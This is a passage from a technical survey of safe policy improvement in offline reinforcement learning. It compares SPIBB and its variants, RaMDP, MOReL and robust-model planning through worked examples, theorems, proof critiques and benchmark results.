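RaMDP's good average also depended on very precise tuning. Its penalty has the form κ/√N(s,a), and in theory κ should be about 100 for this kind of problem. With κ at 0.004 or more, the policy was too cautious to approach the goal. With κ at 0.002 or less, it behaved like unprotected planning. RaMDP worked well at 0.003, about 33,000 times smaller than the theoretical value, and an operator with only a log would have no way to find that setting.

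The one-sided version of SPIBB tied with RaMDP for the best mean, and its worst 1% stayed above the baseline at every log size. The original version did slightly worse on both measures and could fall a little below the baseline with ten episodes and a low threshold. At a threshold of 20, both versions were safe and still came close to the best policy on large logs. Their thresholds could vary much more than RaMDP's penalty without causing a failure.

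### The same grid with data from random actions

Laroche and colleagues then tested a case that Theorem 2 doesn't cover. They replaced the logs with ones from a policy that chose all four actions equally often, and kept the old baseline as the policy to improve on.

Unprotected planning improved greatly. Its results now rose steadily with more data, and even its worst 1% of runs became safe at 100 episodes. This fits the earlier results on coverage, because random actions in a small grid soon produce several records of every state-action pair. RaMDP no longer did better than unprotected planning, and the importance-sampling test was less able to improve on the baseline.

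Both versions of SPIBB still clearly had the best worst-case results, but they were not completely safe with 20 episodes or fewer and a threshold of 10 or less. The original version now did slightly better than the one-sided one. Actions in a random log are rare by chance, so rarity is no longer a sign that an action is bad.

### Strong and weak baselines

For the next test, Laroche and colleagues generated a new environment for each run, with 50 states and four actions. Each action could lead to any of four next states, and the goal was the state hardest to reach. They also generated baselines of different quality, η, scaled so that 0 is the return of random actions and 1 is the best possible return.

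Unprotected planning beat SPIBB when the baseline was poor. At η = 0.1, unprotected planning and RaMDP had the best average and worst-case results. Such a baseline is easy to improve on, and its log covers most actions because it acts almost at random. With small logs, SPIBB copied the bad baseline too often, which hurt its results, but it caught up as the logs grew.

At η = 0.9, one-sided SPIBB had the highest mean return, followed by RaMDP, original SPIBB and, close behind, unprotected planning. But in the worst 1% of runs, only the two SPIBB versions avoided serious losses. They sometimes fell below the baseline, but only slightly. On the paper's scale, a score of −0.5 at η = 0.9 means that the policy was below the baseline by half the gap between the baseline and the best policy, equivalent to a drop from η = 0.9 to 0.85.

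The one-sided version of SPIBB was safe in every test, whatever the baseline's quality, while RaMDP was unsafe when the baseline was strong or the log was small. An operator whose controller is already good therefore has the most reason to use SPIBB. If the controller is little better than random, falling back on it offers little protection, and restricting the planner to it may waste much of the data.

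Scholl and colleagues, who did not develop SPIBB, compared these methods over 10,000 runs on similar random environments and on Wet Chicken, a task in which a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over. Methods that lower the value of uncertain actions generally had the best average results. Methods that restrict the policy, including SPIBB, did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data. The two original SPIBB versions were the weakest of the restrictive methods, though unprotected planning did so badly on Wet Chicken that its worst-case results did not fit on the published chart.

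### A neural-network version

Counting is impossible when states are continuous, so Laroche and colleagues adapted SPIBB to a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns the value of each action directly from the log. For a finite table, this gives the same policy as planning in the fitted model. SPIBB changes only the update, which becomes

Q(s,a) ← r + γ [ Σ_marked π_b(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) + p_u · max_unmarked Q(s′,a′) ]

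where p_u is the baseline's total probability for the unmarked actions in the next state. In the four-action state, the bracket is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.0. An ordinary DQN would use the maximum, 4.

The method also needs a substitute for counts. Laroche and colleagues added up the records of the same action in nearby states, weighting each record by one minus its distance from the current state, or by zero if that distance was more than one. This works when distance has a clear meaning, as it does for positions and speeds. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that standard methods for safe policy improvement don't learn how to represent states. For camera images, a simple distance between pixels could be a poor guide to whether two situations are alike.

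The test was a simplified helicopter task, different from Ross and Bagnell's. The helicopter moved in two dimensions and had nine possible combinations of thrust. An episode ended when the helicopter left a square area or went too fast. Leaving close to one corner gave a reward of up to 10, and going too fast gave a reward of −1. The baseline was a partly trained network that chose its actions with some randomness.

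With logs of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, the unprotected DQN did much worse than the baseline on average. In the worst 10% of its 300 runs, it averaged −1, the lowest possible score. SPIBB beat the baseline's mean with any threshold of 1 or more, and with a threshold of 8 or more it also beat the baseline in the worst 10% of runs. Theorem 2 doesn't apply to neural networks or approximate counts, so the evidence for safety here comes only from the tests.

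The comparison in this experiment was unfair to RaMDP, which performed very badly, because Laroche and colleagues had tried penalty weights only up to 0.1. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) repeated the task in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, using a stricter measure of similarity and a new search for the best settings. With 10,000 transitions, RaMDP averaged 3.21, compared with 2.30 for the baseline and 3.39 for SPIBB. The difference between RaMDP and SPIBB was larger in the worst 10% of runs, where RaMDP averaged 1.65 and SPIBB 2.46. With 3,000 transitions, RaMDP's mean was only 0.85, compared with 3.19 for SPIBB.

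### When the baseline is unknown

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities to copy them. Laroche and colleagues consider this a natural requirement, since the aim is to improve an existing policy and the operator usually has the program that runs it. But in medicine, or when people supervise a dialogue system, the log may show what someone did but not how likely they were to do something else.

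Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the missing probabilities by counting:

π̂_b(a|s) = N(s,a) / N(s)

where N(s) is the number of records from state s. If there are none, every action gets the same probability. Any method with a tolerance of ζ and a failure probability of δ can then use π̂_b in place of the true baseline. Their Theorem 3.2 guarantees an improvement over the true baseline with a larger tolerance,

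ζ + (2R_max/(1−γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

and a failure probability of δ + 2δ′. Here n is the number of episodes, R_max is the largest absolute reward, and the user chooses δ′.

The proof compares the new policy with the true baseline in two steps. The original guarantee limits how far the new policy can fall below the estimated baseline, because the estimated baseline could have produced the same log. The extra term limits how far the estimated baseline can fall below the true one. To derive this term, Simão and colleagues show that the true baseline's occupancy is close to the frequencies in the log. They then argue that the estimated baseline's occupancy must be at least as close, since they fitted that baseline to the same log. This is plausible, but they don't derive it in detail.

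The extra term depends on the number of episodes, not records, because the steps within an episode depend on each other. No choice of threshold can remove it. Otherwise, someone could claim that the best policy had produced an empty log and get a guarantee of matching that policy. The term is also large in practice. For the 5×5 grid, with 1,000 episodes and δ′ = 0.025, it is about 16, although no return there can exceed 1.

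SPIBB performed much better in tests than this bound suggests. On random environments with strong baselines, it did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. Simão and colleagues attribute this to random errors in the estimate. The planner benefits in states where the estimate gives good actions too much probability, and it can often avoid states where bad actions get too much. The estimate also gives zero probability to any action that was never logged in a visited state, so the new policy never takes that action there. With very small logs, however, the worst runs were about as bad as those of the estimated baseline. Once the logs had about 100 episodes, the worst runs were close to those with the true baseline.

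On the helicopter task, Simão and colleagues estimated the baseline in two ways, with approximate counts and with a neural network trained to predict the logged actions. They trained each method on 1,000 logs of each size. The true baseline averaged 2.27.

| Method | Runs above the baseline, 3,000 transitions | Mean return | Return exceeded in 99% of runs | Runs above the baseline, 10,000 transitions | Mean return | Return exceeded in 99% of runs |
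|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 93% | 2.85 | 1.90 | 99% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, network estimate | 58% | 2.29 | 1.43 | 97% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| SPIBB, count estimate | 51% | 2.23 | 1.21 | 93% | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | 0.37 | −0.99 | 88% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Unprotected DQN | 0.1% | −0.77 | −1.00 | 8% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

With 10,000 transitions, an estimated baseline was good enough for SPIBB to improve on the true one in more than nine runs out of ten. RaMDP had a higher mean than either version of SPIBB with an estimated baseline, but its worst runs were much worse. With 3,000 transitions, SPIBB with an estimated baseline did about as well as the true baseline on average and fell below it in more than 40% of runs. The estimated baselines were poor at that size, with mean returns of 1.47 for the network estimate and 1.22 for the count-based one, so much of SPIBB's improvement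 only made up for errors in the policy it was copying. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses SPIBB, assumes a known baseline and mentions estimation as the alternative. An operator who can record the controller's action probabilities along with its actions avoids this loss.

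## Softer constraints and the data the guarantees need

With a threshold of 20, SPIBB cannot change the probability of a state-action pair with 19 records, but can change it freely if the pair has 20. Nadjahi and colleagues replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a budget for changes. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, may change the probability of any action, but a change uses more of the budget when the log has fewer records of that state-action pair.

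### A budget in each state

In every state s, the new policy must satisfy

Σ_a e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ B

The user chooses the budget B. The error limit e(s,a) shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s,a), so with four times as many records, the same change uses half as much of the budget. Within this constraint, the planner picks the action probabilities with the highest average value in the fitted model, recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats. SPIBB is the special case where e is infinite for marked pairs and B/2 for all others. The changes in one state add up to at most 2, so changes to the unmarked pairs can't exceed the budget.

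The table returns to the four-action state from the previous section. To keep the arithmetic simple, e is 1/√N and B is 0.1.

| Action | Records | Value in the model | Error limit | Baseline | SPIBB, threshold 25 | Soft-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 10 | 1 | 0.316 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 40 | 2 | 0.158 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.28 |
| a₃ | 30 | 3 | 0.183 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| a₄ | 20 | 4 | 0.224 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.42 |

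Each shift of probability uses budget for both the action that loses it and the action that gains it. Moving all of a₁'s probability to a₄ uses 0.054, and the remaining 0.046 is enough to move another 0.12 from a₂ to a₄. The average value in the model rises from 2.6 to 3.14, compared with 3.0 for SPIBB, which could not raise a₄'s probability. If a₄ had only two records, its error limit would be 0.71, and the best use of the budget would be to raise a₃'s probability and leave a₄'s at 0.2.

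Nadjahi and colleagues offer an exact version, which solves a small linear programme in every state, and a faster approximate one. The approximate version moves probability from the action with the lowest value to the action with the largest gain per unit of error, until the budget runs out. Both versions give the same answer in this example.

### The flaw in the safety proof

Nadjahi and colleagues proved one bound for policies that meet an extra condition. In every state, choosing one action with the new policy and then following the baseline must have an expected value at least as high as following the baseline throughout. A policy meets this condition in the fitted model after one round of updating. Later rounds use the values of newer policies, so the final policy may not meet it.

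For the full algorithm, they relied on an assumption about how the error limits change from one step to the next. It requires a constant κ below 1/γ such that, for every pair,

Σ_s′,a′ e(s′,a′) π_b(a′|s′) P(s′|s,a) ≤ κ e(s,a)

An error at the next step affects the current value after discounting by γ. If the error limits grow by at most a factor of κ < 1/γ per step, the discounted errors shrink, and their sum is at most e(s,a)/(1−κγ). Without this assumption, the discounted errors may grow.

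Scholl and colleagues gave a small counterexample to the assumption, in which a state's only action leads to one of n end states with equal probability. If n is 4 and the log contains 100 visits to the first state, each end state has about 25 records, so its error limit is about twice the first state's. In general, the average limit grows by a factor of at least √n for any log that contains every end state, and uneven counts make it larger. At γ = 0.95, the assumption allows growth by a factor of only 1.05, but two end states produce at least 1.41. More data doesn't help, because it raises all the counts in the same proportion.

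Most environments branch in this way to some degree. Scholl and colleagues also checked the assumption on randomly generated environments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and log that satisfied it at every pair.

The example refutes the proof but doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe, because the environment it uses offers only one action, so no policy there can do worse than the baseline. The general guarantee is therefore unproven, and so is the version that Simão and colleagues derived for Soft-SPIBB with an estimated baseline. Their result for the original SPIBB doesn't use the assumption.

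### A version with a valid proof

Scholl and colleagues' repair, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and enforces the extra condition at every update. It also estimates the baseline's values in that condition differently. Nadjahi and colleagues computed them from the fitted model and bounded their error with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent quantities. A value computed from a model combines records from across the log, so it is not such an average. The repaired method instead uses Q̂_b(s,a), the average of the discounted returns logged after action a in state s.

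The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference between two policies:

J(π) − J(π_b) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a Q_b(s,a) (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s))

Here Q_b is the true value that Q̂_b estimates, and d_π(s) is the share of its discounted time that π spends in s. Replacing Q_b with Q̂_b makes the inner sum at least zero in every state, because that is the condition the algorithm enforces. The replacement also introduces an error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within e(s,a)·G_max of the truth, where G_max is the largest size of any single observed return and

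e(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) · ln(2|S||A|/δ) )

The budget therefore limits the error in each state to B·G_max. Adding up over the whole run gives

J(π) − J(π_b) ≥ − B G_max/(1−γ)

This limit applies in every state, so it doesn't matter which states the new policy visits, and the bound has no coverage ratio. The bound also lacks the factor 2^|S| from SPIBB's theorem, because the proof needs one average per state-action pair instead of a whole distribution of next states.

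The theorem requires the returns for each pair to be independent, but two visits to the same pair ten steps apart in one episode share most of their later rewards, so their returns are not independent. Using only the first visit in each episode would solve this but discard records. A plant's log is often one long run, which would leave at most one return for each pair.

### Performance with and without a meaningful bound

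In the comparison described in the previous section, a one-sided version of Soft-SPIBB performed best among the methods that restrict the policy. It did so on both tasks, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Its constraint counts only increases in probability, and it has no safety proof. The original Soft-SPIBB came next, slightly ahead of the repaired version, so the extra condition reduced performance only slightly.

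These results don't test the guarantee, because Scholl and colleagues tuned every method for performance alone. On Wet Chicken, the boat task, they gave the repaired method a budget of 1 and set δ to 1. With these settings, the theorem limits the loss to 800 in a task where returns lie between 0 and 80, and this bound holds with a probability of at least zero.

They therefore ran Wet Chicken again with a budget of 0.01, small enough to limit the loss to 8 with 99% confidence. The baseline's return was 29.5 and the best policy's 43.1. They tried Hoeffding's error limit and a tighter one by Maurer and Pontil that shrinks when the recorded returns vary little. The table compares both with DUIPI, a method that estimates the uncertainty of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the value.

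| Steps in the log | Worst 1%, Hoeffding limit | Worst 1%, variance-based limit | Guaranteed return for both | Worst 1%, DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Even with a million steps for only 125 state-action pairs, the repaired method's lower bound on the return was at most 21.5, well below the baseline. The real returns never fell below the bounds in 10,000 runs, which suggests that the bounds are loose. DUIPI's bound is much closer to its performance, but it is approximate because it assumes normally distributed values and ignores correlations between them. Wet Chicken has no separate episodes, so overlapping returns probably violate the independence condition of the repaired method's theorem.

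Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of this test because its guarantee would have needed about two million records of a pair before changing anything. (They print 1.83 million, which matches a failure probability of 95%. Their intended 5% gives 2.07 million.)

### The records that SPIBB's guarantee requires

Solving SPIBB's theorem for the threshold gives

N∧ = 32 V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ )

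This leaves out the improvement the model predicts, which is unknown before planning. The 5×5 gridworld from the previous section has 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a maximum return of 1. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% failure probability, the fraction is 32/(0.01 × 0.0025), or 1.28 million, and the logarithm is 25.6. The threshold is therefore about 33 million records for each state-action pair the planner may change. The longest logs in Laroche and colleagues' experiments had 10,000 episodes of about 18 steps each, or roughly 180,000 records across all 100 pairs.

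Relaxing the confidence barely reduces the data needed. Even a 50% failure probability requires 30 million records. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 reduces the number to 8.2 million, but would permit a loss of half the baseline's return of 0.4.

The experiments used thresholds of up to about 20. At 20, the error term in the theorem is

(4/0.05) · √( (2/20) × 25.6 ) ≈ 128

No return in this gridworld can exceed 1, so the guarantee excludes nothing. The threshold would have to be about 328,000 to bring the error term down to 1. The bound is so large partly because it allows the predicted next-state distribution to be wrong by 1.6 out of a possible 2. It also assumes that every such error changes the return as much as possible and in the same direction.

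A threshold of 20 still prevents a common kind of mistake. In the two-state room, a planner with two records of low fan wrongly chooses low fan 9% of the time, but with 20 records it would do so only 0.13% of the time. This helps explain why the worst runs improved so much in tests.

However, the amount of protection is not guaranteed. If an environment had 1,000 independent pairs like low fan, each with 20 records, one or two would probably still mislead the planner. An operator who picks 20 because it worked on a small grid assumes that the plant is similar to the grid in how random it is and how harmful mistakes are.

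### Splitting each outcome into yes-or-no steps

The factor 2^|S| makes the required number of records grow almost in proportion to the number of states. It comes from the L1 distance, which is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. There are 2^|S| such sets, since each state can be included or excluded, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once.

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by rewriting the environment so that every action has at most two outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a cool room with probability 0.5, a warm room with 0.3 and a hot room with 0.2. The rewritten process reaches one of these rooms in two steps.

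1. The room becomes cool with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the process enters an auxiliary state, x.
2. From x, the room becomes warm with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and hot with probability 0.4.

The path to a warm room has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, as before, and the path to a hot room has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The auxiliary state has no reward, no choice of action and no added discounting, so every policy keeps its return. The same rewriting works on the log. If 100 records contain 50 cool, 30 warm and 20 hot outcomes, they become 100 records of the first step and 50 of the second, and the estimated probabilities stay the same.

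An action with k possible outcomes needs k − 2 auxiliary states, so the rewritten environment has at most |S|²|A| states. Each step has two outcomes and therefore only 2² sets. With these two changes, the logarithm in the formula for N∧ becomes

ln( 8|S|²|A|² / δ )

The number of states now appears only inside a logarithm. For the gridworld, the logarithm falls from 25.6 to 14.3 and the requirement from 33 million to about 18.3 million. The table varies the number of states and keeps the gridworld's other settings.

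| States | Records per pair, original formula | Records per pair, two-outcome formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 million | 18 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 28 million |
| 10,000 | 8.9 billion | 34 million |

Only the proof uses the rewriting, so an operator runs SPIBB as before with a different formula for the threshold. Wienhöft and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in the data needed at around 100 states for a failure probability of 10%, but their formulas give a reduction of about fivefold at that size and tenfold at about 250 states.

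The auxiliary state in the example complicates this argument. It has only 50 records, so it would count as marked with a threshold of 60. SPIBB's proof combines an unmarked action with any marked steps that follow, which would bring back all three outcomes. The paper's main text doesn't discuss this case. Logarithmic growth is still plausible, because Agarwal and colleagues proved it for equally sampled pairs with a different method, which uses the fact that a planner needs only the average value of the next state.

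Wienhöft and colleagues also derive a tighter limit for two-outcome steps from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each value of an unknown probability is, given a series of yes-or-no records. This limit lowers the gridworld's requirement to about 13 million. Its confidence level depends on a uniform prior, which treats every probability as equally likely before the data arrive.

They tested the formulas on the gridworld, Wet Chicken and a 376-state resource-gathering task, with 1,000 runs for each log size. Since the required thresholds were still far too high to be practical, they chose an ordinary threshold for SPIBB, calculated the tolerance it implied, and found the lower thresholds that gave the same tolerance under the new formulas. With the beta formula, the policy began to improve on the gridworld baseline with about half as much data, largely because the threshold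 was lower. This shows that the original threshold was stricter than its guarantee required, but the shared tolerance was still too large to be useful.

### Sharing records between similar actions

Another way to reach a threshold is to let one record count for several pairs. In the gridworld, for example, a move is equally likely to go in the chosen direction wherever the agent stands. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) assume that the operator knows which pairs share the same unknown probabilities. Their version of SPIBB adds up the records of all such pairs before comparing the total with the threshold. If 100 pairs shared one distribution, each would have 100 times as many records on average.

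SPIBB's guarantee still holds after pooling if the assumed sharing is correct, because records from identical random processes are as good as more records from one process. If two components are assumed to fail at the same rate but actually wear differently, pooling can produce a wrong estimate that looks reliable. Pooling also means that an estimate that is misleading by chance affects many pairs at once. In three of the test environments, some policies fell below the baseline, and the falls were worse than under ordinary SPIBB for this reason. In a repeated game of rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect.

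Engelen and colleagues also remove some actions before looking at any data. They calculate the return that can be guaranteed from a state even if every random event goes badly, and the highest return possible after taking a given action there if every event goes well. If the second is lower than the first, no optimal policy takes that action. Pooling and this pruning each reduced the data needed by about two orders of magnitude in some environments. The theorem still implied very large tolerances, such as about 2,895 in a taxi simulation with a threshold of 200.

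*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* uses independence between parts of the state, which can reduce the data the guarantee needs. In SysAdmin, a standard test problem, an operator looks after a ring of computers and can restart one at each step. With 35 machines, there are 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, possible states. But each machine's next condition depends only on its own condition, its two neighbours' conditions and whether the operator restarts it. This gives 16 cases per machine, or 560 in total, and each step of the log provides a record for every machine. As with pooling, the guarantee depends on the independence being real. A shared power supply that could take down several machines together would invalidate it.

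### Planning only in the states that occur

Even with enough data, SPIBB has to calculate a policy for every state, and its computing time grows with the square or cube of the number of states. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) introduces MCTS-SPIBB, which calculates the policy only for the system's current state by simulating many possible futures in the fitted model. At each simulated state, it takes a marked action as often as the baseline would. The rest of the time, it takes an unmarked action, favouring those with high average returns or few trials so far. After the simulations, it uses the estimated values to set the action probabilities by SPIBB's rule.

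Castellini and colleagues prove that this policy approaches SPIBB's as the number of simulations grows, so SPIBB's guarantee holds in the limit. After a finite number of simulations, the search may still favour the wrong unmarked action, and the constant in their error bound grows exponentially with search depth.

In their SysAdmin tests, ordinary SPIBB could handle at most 12 machines, but MCTS-SPIBB improved on the baseline with 13, 20 and 35. It used 4,000 simulations per decision, which took about 12 seconds. With 35 machines, only 4% of actions had reached the threshold of five records, so the policy mostly copied the baseline. Castellini and colleagues report that the improvements also held in the worst 15% of runs, but that is only three of the 20 runs of each policy. The evidence from Wet Chicken is stronger because it comes from 10,000 runs for each log size. In those runs, MCTS-SPIBB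 performed about as well as SPIBB, both on average and in the worst 1%.

With 35 machines, the logarithm is about 24 billion in SPIBB's original formula and about 61 in the two-outcome formula. Although 61 is only about four times the gridworld's value, both formulas still require millions of records per pair, whereas the test used a threshold of five.

*Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) adds SDP-SPIBB, which scales up dynamic programming instead of searching by simulation, and tests both methods on four benchmark problems. Bianchi et al. (2024) address teams of agents, where the number of joint actions also grows very quickly, in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs*. Their method restricts each agent's local actions to meet the safety criteria, then combines local values to choose a joint action. It scaled to versions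 of SysAdmin and drone delivery that earlier methods could not handle. It can combine the values with Max-Plus, a message-passing search that may miss the best joint action when the agents' dependencies form loops. Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli (2025) write in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Single and Multi-Agent Systems* that their algorithms maintain the safety properties of the original approach, but for the tree search, the proof supports this only as the number of simulations goes to infinity.

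### Recent work on other forms of safety

A policy can match the baseline's return and still cause accidents, such as when the baseline is risky. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a separate limit on the chance of entering states that the operator has labelled unsafe. The operator must also know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The method uses the log to calculate a plausible range for each transition probability. For each action, it then finds the lowest plausible chance of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one, assuming all later choices are as safe as possible. A "shield" removes actions whose risk of failing to reach a target safely exceeds a limit, such as 20%.

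With high probability, every action the shield allows is within the limit, but this guarantee covers only one action at a time. For example, an allowed action might have a 19% chance of disaster and otherwise leave the system where it was, with a risk-free action still available. A policy that chooses the risky action for its reward could take it five times, for a total risk of 65%.

The guarantee of improvement changes too. The method removes the forbidden actions from the baseline, shares their probability equally among the allowed ones and then runs SPIBB from this shielded baseline. Any guaranteed improvement is over the shielded baseline, which may have a lower return than the original. SPIBB's proof also requires that the policy it copies produced the log, but the shielded baseline did not. The limit on each action's risk doesn't depend on this requirement.

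In 1,000 runs on each of four tasks, shielding helped most when data were scarce. On a maze with about 118,000 states and two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. The SPIBB thresholds were between 3 and 7, so the support for these results again comes from testing, not from the improvement bound. On the randomly generated environments, even the shielded policies had slightly negative average returns with small logs, which in these tasks means they sometimes reached unsafe states.

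*Deep SPI* studies policies that rely on learned representations, where counting records is impossible. It limits the ratio between an action's new and old probability at each update and proves that, for finite sets of states and actions, the resulting sequence of policies improves and converges. The theorem assumes that states are sampled from the current policy's long-run behaviour, which requires new data after every update. The guarantee therefore does not carry over to a fixed log.

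*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses a held-out test, as Thomas and colleagues did. It covers single decisions between two options, such as whether to treat a patient. The learner may abstain where the evidence is weak, leaving the decision to the baseline. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method kept the rate of wrongly adopting a worse policy at or below 5%. Errors cannot build up over later steps when there is only one decision, so the factors of 1/(1−γ) that increase SPIBB's data requirements do not arise.

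## Penalising plans where the model is uncertain

SPIBB and the joint objective both need a baseline worth keeping. Sometimes there isn't one, because the log mixes data from many controllers or the only existing policy is poor. Pessimism can still protect the planner by lowering the predicted return of any plan that relies on poorly supported predictions. The planner then chooses such a plan only if no other plan has a higher predicted return after the penalty.

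### Ending the plan where the data end

In MOReL, Kidambi and colleagues do this in four steps.

1. Fit a model P̂ to the log.
2. Mark a state-action pair as known if the data guarantee that its model error is at most α. Mark every other pair as unknown.
3. Add a state called HALT, which pays the lowest possible reward and which no action can leave. Change the model so that every unknown pair leads to HALT.
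4. Find the best policy in the changed model.

A pair is unknown whenever the data can't guarantee accuracy, even if the model happens to be right about it.

In the two-action example, the unlogged action b now leads to HALT. Its predicted return falls from 9 to 0, so the planner picks the logged action a, which earns 4.5. If b really leads to zero reward, this choice avoids the whole loss. If b really leads to a reward of 1 forever, MOReL loses 4.5 because the data don't show what b earns. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the planner's choice, because HALT's reward falls too, whereas it did change the choice under the convention of ending the process after an unlogged action.

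In the two-state room, the planner's choice depends on α. The earlier limits on the model error were 0.11 for the cool room, 0.33 for high fan in the warm room and 2.34 for low. With α = 0.5, only low is unknown, and the planner correctly chooses high. With α = 0.3, high is unknown too. Both settings then lead to HALT, so the planner compares only their immediate rewards and chooses low, which saves 0.2 on the fan but loses 1.62 overall. SPIBB would have copied the baseline here, but MOReL has no baseline to copy.

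### Why the learned policy's path drops out

Let Ĵ_H(π) be the return of π in the changed model, and J_H(π) its return in the real environment if unknown pairs led to HALT there too. These two processes treat unknown pairs identically and differ only at known pairs, where the model error is at most α. The simulation lemma therefore gives

|Ĵ_H(π) − J_H(π)| ≤ ½Hα

Now compare the real environment with and without HALT. Let T_π be the number of steps before π first takes an unknown action in the real environment, with T_π infinite if it never does. The rewards are the same until then. Afterwards HALT pays the least possible, so it can only lower the return, and by no more than the full span of returns, R/(1−γ), discounted by T_π steps:

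J(π) − R/(1−γ) · E[γ^T_π] ≤ J_H(π) ≤ J(π)

Putting the two results together gives Kidambi and colleagues' Theorem 1:

J(π) − ½Hα − R/(1−γ) · E[γ^T_π] ≤ Ĵ_H(π) ≤ J(π) + ½Hα

The changed model can underrate a policy severely, but it can never overrate one by more than ½Hα. Suppose the planner's policy π̂ is within ε_plan of the best return in the changed model. Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ_H(π̂) − ½Hα ≥ Ĵ_H(π⋆) − ε_plan − ½Hα

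and applying the theorem's lower limit to π⋆ gives Corollary 2:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_plan + Hα + R/(1−γ) · E[γ^T_π⋆]

The argument uses the real return of π̂ only once, and the limit there is ½Hα wherever π̂ goes. A bad policy can't win by visiting unknown pairs, because the model never exaggerates what lies beyond them. The best policy can still lose by visiting them, and the last term measures how much. (If the planner also has to estimate the distribution of starting states, the bound grows by R/(1−γ) times the L1 error of that estimate.)

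With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, the last term is 10 if the best policy starts with an unknown action, 1.2 if it first takes one after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. Kidambi and colleagues also give a looser version that replaces E[γ^T_π⋆] with μ/(1−γ), where μ is the best policy's occupancy of unknown pairs. If the policy takes unknown actions at every step from step 20 onwards, the looser term is 12 instead of 1.2, because it counts every visit and not just the first. The looser term scales as μ/(1−γ)², as does the loss that no method can avoid.

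Making the term Hα small still takes a lot of data. In the room, H is 108 and returns span 12, so the bound excludes nothing unless α is below about 0.11. By the formula used earlier, that takes about 900 records of each pair.

### When MOReL also protects the logging policy

The proof of Corollary 2 works for any comparison policy. If that policy is the one that produced the log, the extra term depends on how soon it takes an unknown action. The room's old controller chose low in two of 102 warm steps. With low marked as unknown, the extra term is 0.48, so the bound allows a small decline even if the model is exact everywhere else.

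Lemma 3 shows that this term disappears if the log consists of independent runs of the logging policy and is long enough for every pair that this policy ever visits to become known. The shortfall against the logging policy is then at most ε_plan plus a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs. This is safe policy improvement with a positive tolerance, whereas the joint objective's tolerance was zero.

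The number of runs must be at least on the order of 1/d_min², where d_min is the logging policy's occupancy of its rarest pair. If that pair makes up 0.2% of the occupancy, this is 250,000 runs, before constant and logarithmic factors. The sampling error also grows as the smallest nonzero transition and starting probabilities shrink. The proof uses these quantities to set α, but an operator usually knows none of them. The lemma is therefore most useful for a small, finite problem in which no pair the logging policy visits is very rare. It doesn't cover a baseline other than the logging policy.

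### Planning for the worst model that fits the log

MOReL judges each state-action pair separately. Uehara and Sun judge whole models instead. Their method keeps every model in a chosen class that explains the log nearly as well as the best fit, and then picks the policy with the highest worst-case return:

π̂ = argmax_π min_{M∈U} J_M(π)

U = { M : L(M) ≥ max L − ξ }

Here L(M) is the average log-probability that M assigns to the recorded next states, and ξ sets how much worse a model may fit them than the best-fitting model does.

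In the room example, suppose that U contains every model under which the log is at least one-twentieth as probable as under the best fit, and that only the two cooling probabilities in the warm room are uncertain. The chance of cooling could then be as low as 0.22 on low and 0.69 on high. The worst-case returns are 5.14 for low and 7.19 for high, so the planner chooses high.

The guarantee has the same one-sided structure as MOReL's. Write J_low(π) for the worst return of π over U. If U contains the true dynamics, J_low(π) is never above J(π), and

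J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) − J_low(π̂) ≤ J(π′) − J_low(π′)

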